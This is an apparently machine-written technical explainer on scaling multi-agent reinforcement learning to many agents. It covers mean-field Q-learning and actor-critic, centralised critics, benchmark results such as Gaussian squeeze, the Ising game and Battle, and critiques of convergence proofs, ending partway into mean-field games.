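# Deep multi-agent reinforcement learning with large numbers of agents: mean-field and sub-population approaches

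## What goes wrong when many agents learn at the same time?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns to adjust its behaviour to earn more reward. The agents might be soldiers in a video game, dispatchers that place jobs on servers, or programs that bid for online advertising. Deep methods use neural networks to store what the agents learn. Much of the early work involved at most a few tens of agents, and the methods that grew out of it run into trouble with hundreds. Mean-field methods address this by summarising the other agents around each agent as an average or a distribution. Sub-population methods keep one such summary for each type or group of agents.

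### Learning with one agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards without knowing the transition probabilities.

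Many algorithms go by way of the Q-function. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. An agent with the Q-function of the best policy could simply pick the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it nudges its estimate:

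$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the right values under fairly mild conditions. One condition is exploration, which means the agent must keep trying actions that it does not currently rate best. The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities do not change.

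Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. They can use the raw reward total from each trial or train a second network, the critic, to estimate the Q-function. When there is a critic, the policy network is called the actor.

### Many agents: the stochastic game

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends this model to $N$ agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. The agents share one set of states and one discount factor, but each has its own set of actions and its own reward function. At each step all the agents choose at once, forming the joint action $\boldsymbol{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the whole joint action.

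So does the Q-function. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it for agent $j$ as

$$Q^j_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = r^j(s,\boldsymbol{a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v^j_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s')\right]$$

where $v^j_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s')$ is what agent $j$ can expect to earn from the next state onward if everyone follows the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

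"The best policy" now has no meaning until one fixes what the others do. A policy that earns agent $j$ the most while the others' policies stay fixed is a best response to them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest: for every agent $j$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^j$,

$$v^j(s;\, \pi^j_*, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-j}_*) \ge v^j(s;\, \pi^j, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-j}_*)$$

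with $-j$ standing for everybody except $j$. A stochastic game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one. It may have several, and they need not be equally good. Two friends who want to meet and both go to the worse of two cafés are in equilibrium, since neither gains by moving alone.

Games fall into three settings, depending on how the agents' rewards are related. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, so the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, though other equilibria can be worse, as in the café example. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, and most of the theory covers only two players. All other games are mixed, including road traffic and battles between two teams.

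In practice, agents often observe only part of the state, which makes optimal policies much harder to find even when the agents cooperate fully. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) describes the worst-case computation time as essentially doubly exponential, compared with polynomial time for a single agent that observes the full state.

### Joint actions multiply

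Suppose each agent has 10 actions. A single agent then needs 10 Q-values for each state. Two agents have 100 joint actions, three have 1,000, and 100 agents have $10^{100}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No table can store a Q-value for each of these joint actions, and a central controller that picks the joint action for everyone has to search the same space.

A neural network avoids the table. It can take each agent's action as a list of ten zeros and ones, so its input grows in proportion to $N$, and 100 agents add only 1,000 numbers. But there are still as many joint actions as before. A training run of a million steps covers at most one part in $10^{94}$ of the joint actions in a single state, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

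### The environment shifts under each learner

An agent could ignore the others and treat them as part of the scenery. From where it stands, the probability of reaching $s'$ after its own action $a^i$ is then an average over what everyone else might do:

$$P(s'|s,a^i) = \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}^{-i}} P(s'|s,a^i,\boldsymbol{a}^{-i})\;\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}(\boldsymbol{a}^{-i}|s)$$

The transition probabilities each agent faces depend on the other agents' policies, so they change as the others learn, even though the environment's own dynamics stay the same. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption behind Q-learning's convergence guarantee.

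Suppose 100 drivers choose each day between two equally good roads. On Monday, 30 of them take the northern road and find it fast. All the drivers update their estimates, and on Tuesday 90 of them take that road and get stuck in a jam. Their estimates were right when they formed them, but became wrong because so many drivers changed their choice at the same time.

Non-stationarity also undermines experience replay, a standard deep Q-learning technique that stores old transitions and trains on them again, because the other agents behaved differently when those transitions were recorded.

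Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, pointed out that the transitions become stationary again if the learner conditions on the actions of all the agents, because $P(s'|s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ is the same whatever policies produced those actions. The Q-values still drift, because future rewards depend on what the other agents will do later. The learner also needs a Q-function over joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with $N$, so the function becomes too large to learn when there are many agents. An agent that ignores the others' actions avoids this growth, but its transitions keep changing as the others learn.

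### Exploration drowns the signal

Every agent has to explore, and its exploration disturbs the rewards of the others. This creates the credit assignment problem: when a team's reward goes up, an agent cannot determine whether its own new action helped or another agent's did.

Its effect on policy gradients is easy to put into a formula. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, following earlier analysis, split the variance of one agent's gradient estimate into a part from its own exploration and a part from everyone else's:

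$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g^i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

With hundreds of agents, the second term is nearly all of it. To keep the estimate equally accurate, the learner must average over more trials as $N$ grows.

Yang and Liu also measured this variance in a one-step congestion game, where each of $N$ agents assigns one unit of demand to one of $N$ resources and all of them share the penalty for overloading. The game is simple enough that they could compute the exact gradient and compare the estimates with it. The variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold rise for 300 times as many agents, which is somewhat worse than the formula predicts.

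Learning is even harder when agents earn a reward only if all of them act correctly. Lowe and colleagues analysed $N$ agents who each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and share a reward of 1 only if all choose 1. (Their printed proposition rewards any unanimous choice, but the proof uses this version. The result depends on it, because the true gradient at the starting point would be zero if either unanimous choice were rewarded.) The agents learn from a trial only when all of them happen to choose 1, so the chance of a gradient step in the right direction is $0.5^N$. That is about one in a thousand for 10 agents and about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for 100. The variance of the gradient estimate also shrinks as the number of agents grows. But the true gradient shrinks faster than the estimate's standard deviation, so the signal-to-noise ratio, which matters more for learning, still falls.

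*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound for continuous actions. Each of $n$ agents must flip its own part of the state, and the goal is reached only when all have done so. If agents explore by adding bell-shaped random noise to a preferred action, their chance of reaching the goal is at most $0.45^n$, or about one in 2,900 for ten agents. Lowe and colleagues call their own example somewhat artificial, and most tasks give partial credit. With partial credit, the noise still grows, but in proportion to the number of agents rather than exponentially.

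### Remedies that work for small numbers

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Any single-agent algorithm can be used, and no simulator or communication channel is needed. There are few theoretical guarantees because independent learners can fail to converge, but Zhang and colleagues note that they often perform acceptably in practice.

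With parameter sharing, all agents, or all agents of the same type, train and use one neural network. They can still behave differently because each feeds its own observation into the network. At every step the network learns from $N$ agents' experience, and the number of weights does not grow with the population. Agents that share a network must have the same capabilities. Parameter sharing alone does not stop the environment from changing as other agents learn, or remove the noise from their exploration.

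Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common approach. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information from all agents, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. An influential example is MADDPG, an algorithm by Lowe and colleagues. Each agent has an actor that takes only local input and a critic, used only during training, that takes the observations and actions of all agents.

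In a test of cooperative communication, one agent knew which of three landmarks was the target and had to signal this to a second agent, which could move but did not know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG pair reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for the same algorithm without the shared critic. In a second task, where the agents had to spread out over several landmarks, MADDPG cut collisions by 44% with three agents but only 14% with six. This suggests that the benefit may shrink as the number of agents grows, though two team sizes in one task are too few to establish a trend.

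Later theory has also weakened the case for the centralised critic. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared a critic that takes the joint action with one that takes only the agent's own action, assuming that both give exact values. The joint critic's value jumps about with whatever the others happened to do in that trial, while the individual critic's value already averages over them. The extra variance of the joint version is at most

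$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that any one agent's action can make to the expected return and $B_i$ caps how sharply agent $i$'s policy responds to its parameters. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents $n$. Subtracting a counterfactual baseline, meaning the average value over the agent's own possible actions with the others' actions fixed, takes $n$ out of the bound.

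Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised and decentralised critics with access to the agents' histories yield the same gradient on average, so a centralised critic cannot fix the coordination failures of independent learners. Across a wide range of benchmarks, they found no significant difference in performance between the two kinds of critic on most tasks.

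These results seem to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who argued that a centralised critic lowers variance by taking the other agents' actions into account. The disagreement is mostly about how the critic is trained. An exact individual critic would be ideal, but in practice the critic has to be learned from returns that contain noise from other agents, and its targets move as their policies change. A joint critic has steadier targets but passes more noise to the actor. Which effect is larger depends on the task and the number of agents.

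### Why the joint critic fails in the hundreds

With 500 agents and 10 actions each, a joint critic has 5,000 action inputs, of which 10 belong to the agent whose policy it is meant to improve. It must isolate the effect of those 10 while the other 4,990 change at random from trial to trial, and its training data cover almost none of the possible combinations. If every agent has its own critic, as in MADDPG, there are 500 such networks to train. The input size is also fixed in advance, so the design fails when the population changes. Yang and colleagues therefore left centralised critics out of a battle simulation in which agents die during the fight.

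Yang and colleagues tested a centralised critic in a resource-allocation game called Gaussian squeeze, where each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and the reward depends on how close the total comes to a target. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000, neither the centralised critic nor independent learners learned anything. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated noise from all the agents' exploration.

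Noise is probably part of the cause, but the games also differ in how far random play starts from the best total. The target stayed at 400 throughout. By the printed reward formula, the best total is about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random already average 450. Random choices by 500 agents add up to about 2,250, where the reward is practically zero. The small game is therefore nearly solved before training starts, while the large ones start with almost no reward to learn from. The failure at 500 is real, since the mean-field methods did learn there, but it cannot be attributed to noise alone.

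Yang and Liu found problems with far fewer agents, in a cloud-scheduling task with servers of differing efficiency. They compared their own method, which uses a mathematical model of the system as extra guidance, with two versions of a standard policy-gradient algorithm, one with a centralised value function and one fully independent. All three performed about equally with two agents. With ten, the guided method scored −9.7 (closer to zero is better), while the centralised version scored −29.4 and the independent one −28.7, even though the two standard versions had trained for two and a half times as many episodes. The centralised value function did not help here, and neither standard version converged at the larger scales.

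### Homogeneity and anonymity

Large populations are tractable because their members are often alike. Agents are homogeneous if they have the same actions, rewards and dynamics, so that swapping two of them, along with their states, changes nothing. Anonymity is a weaker condition: an agent's reward and the next state depend on how many others are in each state and take each action, but not on which ones. Homogeneity in this sense implies anonymity, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a commuter and a tourist on the same motorway are both affected only by how many cars are ahead of them, regardless of who is driving, but they have different goals for the journey.

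Anonymity reduces the $10^{100}$ joint actions of 100 agents with 10 actions each to about $4.3 \times 10^{12}$ distinct counts of how many agents take each action. That is still too many for a table, but ten fractions, one per action, can describe any of them, and ten are still enough for a million agents. The mean action, the fraction of an agent's neighbours that take each action, is a summary of this kind.

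If agents are also homogeneous, one policy or one Q-function can serve them all, which parameter sharing also requires. Yang and colleagues assume homogeneity within each agent's neighbourhood to argue that averaging errors tend to cancel out. Yang and Liu left mean-field methods out of their cloud-scheduling comparison because their agents were not alike. Real populations are often mixed too, so the obvious next step is to divide them into types whose members are alike.

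## How does averaging the neighbours make the problem manageable?

In 2018, Yang and colleagues proposed that each agent should learn from the average of its neighbours' actions instead of from each action separately. They borrowed the idea from physics, where mean-field theory replaces the effects of many particles on one particle with a single average effect. They introduced two algorithms, mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) and mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC). Later methods that weight the average, or keep a separate average for each type of agent, build on these algorithms.

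### From the joint action to the mean action

Agent $j$'s Q-function takes everyone's actions as input. Yang and colleagues begin by assuming that it is an average over separate two-agent interactions, one with each neighbour:

$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol a)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal N(j)}\frac{Q^j(s,a^j,a^k)}{N^j}$$

Here $\mathcal N(j)$ is the set of $j$'s neighbours and $N^j$ is their number. The designer decides which agents count as neighbours. On a grid they might be the agents in adjacent cells, and in a small game they might be all the agents. Distant agents still influence $j$ indirectly, because $j$'s neighbours have neighbours of their own.

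The next step is to write each action as a list of $D$ numbers, one for each possible action, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' lists is the mean action $\bar a^j$, whose entry $d$ is the fraction of neighbours that chose action $d$. Each neighbour's action equals this mean plus a deviation, $a^k=\bar a^j+\delta a^{j,k}$, and the deviations add up to zero.

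Taylor's theorem expresses the value at $a^k$ through the value and slope at the mean, plus a remainder $R^{j,k}$ that depends on how sharply the function curves:

$$Q^j(s,a^j,a^k)=Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)+\nabla Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\cdot\delta a^{j,k}+\tfrac12 R^{j,k}$$

Now average this over the neighbours. The slope is the same for all of them, so the middle term becomes the slope times the average deviation, which is zero. That leaves

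$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol a)\approx Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$$

The error is half the average remainder. The agent now needs a function of the state, its own action and one list of $D$ fractions. The length of this list does not depend on the number of neighbours.

Yang and colleagues justify dropping the remainder by showing that each $R^{j,k}$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, where $M$ caps how fast the slope of the pairwise function can change. They add that the remainders tend to cancel out when the neighbours are alike. But the bound only limits the total error to $M$, however many neighbours there are. If the function curves upwards everywhere, all the remainders are positive and none cancel. The deviations are not small either. When neighbours spread evenly over ten actions, each one's list lies about 0.95 from the mean, out of a maximum of about 1.41.

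### The average can be exact

With discrete actions there is a simpler argument that needs no approximation. Fix the state and agent $j$'s own action, and let $q_d$ be the pairwise value when a neighbour takes action $d$. If the same $q_d$ apply to every neighbour, then adding up neighbour by neighbour gives the same result as adding up action by action:

$$\frac{1}{N^j}\sum_k q_{a^k}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\bar a^j_d\,q_d$$

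The right-hand side is a linear function of the mean action, and it is exact for any number of neighbours. The curvature in the Taylor argument only concerns values between the pure actions, where no neighbour ever acts. We can therefore fill in those values with a straight line, which makes $M$ zero.

The assumptions that matter come before the Taylor expansion. The neighbours' effects must add up pair by pair (additivity), and neighbours that take the same action must have the same effect (anonymity).

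If an agent and its 99 neighbours each have 10 possible actions, there are $10^{99}$ combinations of neighbours' actions. If the neighbours are anonymous, so that only the number taking each action matters, this falls to about $3.9\times10^{12}$ possible sets of counts. If their effects also add up, the agent needs one value for each pair of its own action and a neighbour's action, or 100 values per state.

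In practice the method does not need additivity, because a neural network that takes the mean action as input does not have to be linear in it. Suppose an agent has two neighbours and earns 1 if both attack and 0 otherwise. Its reward is then 0 when the fraction of attackers is 0 or ½, and 1 when the fraction is 1. No straight line fits these three points, but a network can easily learn them. As long as the number of neighbours stays the same, the fractions determine the counts, so the network can in principle represent any function of the counts.

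Nothing of the kind rescues the method when anonymity fails. Suppose that advancing pays off only if the left neighbour attacks, because only an attack from that side gives cover:

| Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Fraction attacking | Reward for advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks | waits | ½ | +1 |
| waits | attacks | ½ | −1 |

The two situations have the same mean action but opposite rewards. If they occur equally often, the learner values advancing at 0, the same as staying put, and cannot tell when to advance. More training or a larger network would not help, because the input does not distinguish the two situations. Adding the neighbours' positions to the state helps only if the agent can also see which of them attacked. Separate averages for known types of neighbour, or weighted averages, can recover some of the information about which neighbour did what.

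The choice of neighbourhood can also discard information. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulated business whose workers choose to serve themselves, serve the group, or balance the two. Part of each worker's reward depends on what everyone does. The paper compared mean actions with raw counts, using two existing actor-critic algorithms and five patterns of connection between workers. With 100 workers, the count-based learners always reached the best policy, worth 11,910. The mean-field learners matched that when all workers were neighbours, but reached 9,960 when the workers formed a circle, 9,450 on a lattice, 6,120 on a star and 6,000 on a tree.

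He et al. attribute the gap to the pairwise approximation. But the counts covered the whole workforce, whereas the mean action covered only the neighbours, and the two methods tied only where the neighbourhood included everyone. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of leaving people out of the average. The mean-field learners did converge in about 43% fewer episodes.

### MF-Q and MF-AC

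MF-Q is Q-learning on the smaller function. After agent $j$ takes action $a^j$, receives reward $r^j$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates

$$Q^j_{t+1}(s,a^j,\bar a^j)=(1-\alpha)\,Q^j_t(s,a^j,\bar a^j)+\alpha\left[r^j+\gamma\,v^j_t(s')\right]$$

Ordinary Q-learning would put the highest Q-value of the next state where $v^j_t(s')$ stands. MF-Q uses the average value under the agent's own policy, given the mean action that its neighbours' policies produce:

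$$v^j_t(s')=\sum_{a^j}\pi^j_t(a^j|s',\bar a^j)\;\mathbb E_{\bar a^j\sim\boldsymbol\pi^{-j}_t}\!\left[Q^j_t(s',a^j,\bar a^j)\right]$$

The policy is a softmax, also known as a Boltzmann policy, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely:

$$\pi^j_t(a^j|s,\bar a^j)=\frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\,Q^j_t(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\left(\beta\,Q^j_t(s,a',\bar a^j)\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta=5$. Its inverse, $T=1/\beta$, is the temperature, and a high temperature means a lot of random exploration. (The 2018 paper prints a minus sign in front of $\beta$, which would make the worst action the likeliest. The sign is positive in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey that Yang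 co-wrote.)

An agent needs the mean action to choose its own action, but the mean action does not exist until everyone has chosen. Yang and colleagues get around this by having agents respond to the previous mean action. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Mean Field Games*, point out that this can hurt performance, since the agents give their best response to a situation that has already passed, like drivers who all avoid yesterday's jam. Subramanian and colleagues also object that the agents need information about other agents' behaviour, which may not be available in a real system.

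With neural networks, training goes round this loop:

1. Each agent draws an action from its softmax policy, using the current mean action.
2. The algorithm computes the new mean actions from the actions drawn.
3. The agents act, and a replay buffer stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and mean actions.
4. The algorithm samples old transitions and computes the target $r^j+\gamma v^j(s')$ with a slowly updated copy of the network. The stored mean action stands in for the next one.
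5. It adjusts the Q-network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.

MF-AC is an actor-critic method that uses the mean-field Q-function as its critic. The critic learns as in MF-Q. The actor follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta^j}J(\theta^j)\approx\nabla_{\theta^j}\log\pi_{\theta^j}(a^j|s)\;Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$$

As Yang and colleagues write it, the actor sees only the state, so the neighbours' actions affect it only through the critic during training.

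### A worked example on a small grid

Yang and colleagues illustrate MF-Q with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid. The edges wrap around, so that each agent has exactly four neighbours. Every agent chooses up or down, and its reward depends on how many neighbours made the same choice: −2 if none did, then −1, 0, 1, and finally 2 if all four did. The grid has no changing state, so the update shrinks to

$$Q^j(a^j,\bar a^j)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^j(a^j,\bar a^j)+\alpha\,r^j$$

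with $\bar a^j$ now a single number, the fraction of neighbours that chose up. It can be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so an agent's whole table has 10 entries, against 32 if it kept the four neighbours apart.

When the agent in the bottom-left corner and all its neighbours choose down, the agent receives a reward of 2. Its current estimate for down with $\bar a^j=0$ is 0.82 and the step size is 0.1, so the new estimate is $0.82+0.1\times(2-0.82)\approx0.94$. (The original caption prints an up arrow for this entry, which must be a mistake, since an agent earns 2 only by matching its neighbours.) Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 2, and the estimate eventually settles there.

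The averaging is exact in this game. If a matching neighbour has a pairwise value of 2 and a mismatching one −2, an agent that chooses up with three neighbours up and one down gets $(3\times2-2)/4=1$, which matches the reward rule. Up is worth $4\bar a^j-2$ and down is worth $2-4\bar a^j$, both linear in the mean action $\bar a^j$.

### Gaussian squeeze

The first of the larger experiments is the resource-allocation game in which the joint critic failed. If $x$ is the total of the numbers that the agents pick, the reward is

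$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

with $\mu=400$ and $\sigma=200$. Independent Q-learning failed too once there were 500 agents, and so did two variants of it that favour actions with a record of good rewards. Only MF-Q and MF-AC learned in the games with 500 and 1,000 agents, and MF-Q converged faster.

This reward breaks the pairwise assumption. The value of one agent's number depends on the sum of all the others through a bell-shaped curve, and no average of two-agent terms can reproduce that. The method still works because the mean action, taken over all agents, determines the total. Weighting each number by the fraction of agents that chose it gives the average, and multiplying that by the number of agents gives the total. A network with this input only has to learn one curve. The joint critic received the same information spread over up to a thousand separate actions, and the independent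 learners did not receive it at all. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen summary makes learning easier, but it is not evidence for the pairwise derivation.

### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simple model of magnetism. Each site on a grid has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to align. Yang and colleagues turned it into a game on a 20 × 20 grid, with 400 agents and the reward

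$$r^j=h^ja^j+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k\in\mathcal N(j)}a^ja^k$$

where $h^j$ is an outside magnetic field, which they set to zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards alignment. With $\lambda=1$ this is the 3 × 3 game on a larger grid. The agents knew nothing of the formula and learned from their rewards alone.

Physicists already know how this model behaves, so Yang and colleagues could check MF-Q against a standard Monte Carlo simulation of the same grid. The simulation flips one random spin at a time and accepts or rejects the flip according to the change in energy. They measured the order parameter, $|N_\uparrow-N_\downarrow|/N$, which is 1 when all spins agree and near 0 when they are random. MF-Q and the simulation gave almost the same curve over a range of temperatures, and both lost order suddenly at about 1.2, the Curie point. At 0.9 the spins mostly stayed aligned,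 at 1.2 they broke into patches, and well above that they were disordered. The prediction error of the Q-function was small at low temperatures and grew near the Curie point, where the rewards were noisiest.

This is a strong check that the learning procedure works, but it does not test the approximation. The Ising reward is additive and treats all neighbours alike, so averaging them loses nothing. Mean-field theory in physics is much less accurate on this model. On an infinite square grid, it puts the Curie point at 4 times the strength of the coupling between two spins, whereas Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives about 2.27. The theory replaces the neighbours with their long-run average, which removes local fluctuations. An MF-Q agent keeps those fluctuations because it responds to what its own four neighbours have just done.

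### The Battle game

The test later researchers have reused most comes from MAgent, a platform for simulating very large populations in a grid world. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) reported in *MAgent* that the platform could host up to a million agents on one server with one graphics processor. In its Battle environment, two armies fight, and each soldier sees its own surroundings and can move or attack. Zheng and colleagues tried three standard single-agent algorithms with parameter sharing and found that deep Q-learning did best. Armies trained by playing against themselves learned to encircle the enemy.

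Yang and colleagues used 64 soldiers on each side. A soldier earned a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one. It lost 0.005 for each move and 0.1 for attacking an empty cell or for being hit or killed. They trained MF-Q, MF-AC, independent Q-learning and an ordinary actor-critic for 2,000 rounds of self-play each, then set the trained armies against one another for another 2,000 rounds. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reused these settings, gives a round length of 400 steps.

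MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat the ordinary actor-critic. More surprisingly, independent Q-learning, which has no information about the mean action, did far better than MF-AC. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256. In this game, the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more than whether the agents knew what their neighbours were doing. Yang and colleagues suggest that replaying shuffled old experience made learning steadier. They also note that Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which might help an agent find a good response while the others are still changing. Their first suggestion is somewhat at odds with the usual worry that old experience misleads agents whose opponents have since changed.

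Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the 64-a-side contest, and MF-Q again beat independent Q-learning. They also tested agents in larger armies than they had trained in, pitting policies trained with 64 soldiers a side against MF-Q policies trained with 100 or 400. MF-Q performed worst of the three methods they compared, and they conclude that it needs retraining whenever the population grows. One probable reason is that the mean action gives the proportion of neighbours taking each action but not how many there are. One attacker among ten neighbours and ten attackers among a hundred give the same mean action, but the second situation is far more dangerous.

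*SCoUT* (2026) still uses Battle, with 64 agents on each side and the same basic rewards, but limits fights to 200 steps and pits the trained army against a fixed, pretrained opponent. Win rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the game has the same name.

### Does MF-Q converge?

Yang and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for the version of MF-Q that stores its Q-values in a table. In a game with finitely many states, the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

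- The agents try everything infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- Each agent keeps exploring for ever but becomes greedy in the limit (Assumption 2). For a softmax policy this means that the temperature falls to zero.
- Every stage game met during training has a Nash equilibrium of a special kind (Assumption 3).

A stage game is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the current Q-values in a state. The special equilibrium must be either a global optimum, where every agent gets its highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating and none loses if the others deviate.

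Assumption 3 comes from Nash Q-learning, an earlier method in which agents compute an equilibrium of the stage game at every update. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample to a central lemma in the original 1998 convergence proof and proposed stronger assumptions to repair it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, objected that these assumptions must hold for all the intermediate Q-values, not only for the true game. They thought a game was extremely unlikely to meet this requirement, and that it would be hard to check in advance. The condition is still used, for example in the Nash Q-learning analysis of *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024).

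Battle does not seem to meet this condition. The soldier that strikes the fatal blow gets the reward of 5, so two soldiers attacking the same enemy each gain more by striking it themselves, and no outcome is best for everybody. At a saddle point, no soldier would be worse off when others changed their behaviour, but a soldier is worse off when its comrades stop helping.

Yang and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong but say it does not seem necessary in practice, citing similar findings in Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). Those findings are more mixed than this suggests. Hu and Wellman ran two small grid games that both violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. The second result is more worrying because large populations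 often have several equilibria.

A further difficulty lies inside the proof. To break the circle between actions and mean action, Yang and colleagues rely on their Proposition 1: if the temperature is right, the softmax step is a contraction, meaning that repeating it brings any two starting points closer together until only one answer is left. The proposition asks for a "sufficiently low temperature β", but the proof in the appendix ends by requiring

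$$T>\frac{K}{2}$$

where $K$ caps how strongly an action can affect the Q-value. So the temperature must be high and the agents must explore a lot. (The 2020 survey has it the wrong way round and says that a large $\beta$ gives a contraction.) Assumption 2 sends the temperature to zero. Unless actions stop mattering altogether, the temperature must at some point drop below $K/2$, and from then on the proposition no longer applies. The proof also compares policies with the mean action held fixed, although the circle it is supposed to break runs through the mean action.

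The 3 × 3 grid makes the conflict visible. Suppose the Q-values are already correct, and simplify by letting each agent's neighbours match the whole population, of which a fraction $m$ chose up last time. Up is worth $4m-2$ and down $2-4m$, so the softmax gives the next fraction:

$$m_{\text{next}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(8m-4)}}$$

This curve is steepest at $m=½$, where its slope is $2\beta$, so it is a contraction only if $2\beta<1$, meaning the temperature is above 2. Above that temperature, the population settles at $m=½$ from any starting point, with everyone choosing at random and earning 0 on average. Below it, the agents begin to coordinate. At a temperature of 1 there are two stable outcomes, with about 98% of the agents choosing up or about 98% choosing down, and average rewards are close to the maximum of 2. The agents settle on whichever direction was ahead at the start.

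## What does an infinite population look like, and does it compete or cooperate?

Letting each agent's neighbours match the whole population was a simplification on the 3 × 3 grid. If the population were infinite and each agent responded to all of it, the formula for the fraction $m$ that chooses up would be exact, because the randomness in individual choices would average out. This limit is the second meaning of "mean field". A mean-field game models infinitely many agents, each pursuing its own reward and each too small to affect the rest.

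Two groups developed the idea independently in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from statistical physics and described very many "rational players", each of whom chooses the best strategy from limited, overall information about everyone else. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, built their theory on a consistency condition, which requires that each agent's behaviour is optimal given the "mass effect" of the population and that the agents' combined behaviour produces that same mass effect. Both groups worked in continuous time with differential equations, while reinforcement learning mostly uses a version with discrete steps.

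### How the population moves

The population distribution $\mu$ lists the fraction of agents in each state. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, define an operator $\Gamma_P$ that moves it forward one step when everyone follows policy $\pi$:

$$\Gamma_P(\mu,\pi)(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a,\mu)$$

The fraction of agents in state $s'$ at the next step is a sum over all states $s$ and actions $a$. Each term is the fraction of agents that are in $s$ and take $a$, multiplied by the probability that they move to $s'$. The transition probabilities can themselves depend on $\mu$, so agents can move more slowly in a crowd. With infinitely many agents, the sum gives the actual fraction in $s'$, whereas in a finite population it would give only the average.

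Suppose a virus spreads through a vast network of computers, and let $\mu$ now be the fraction infected. Each day a healthy computer catches the virus with probability $0.5\mu$. The owner of an infected computer repairs it with probability $\pi$, and it is healthy the next day. Then

$$\mu_{\text{next}}=(1-\pi)\,\mu+0.5\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

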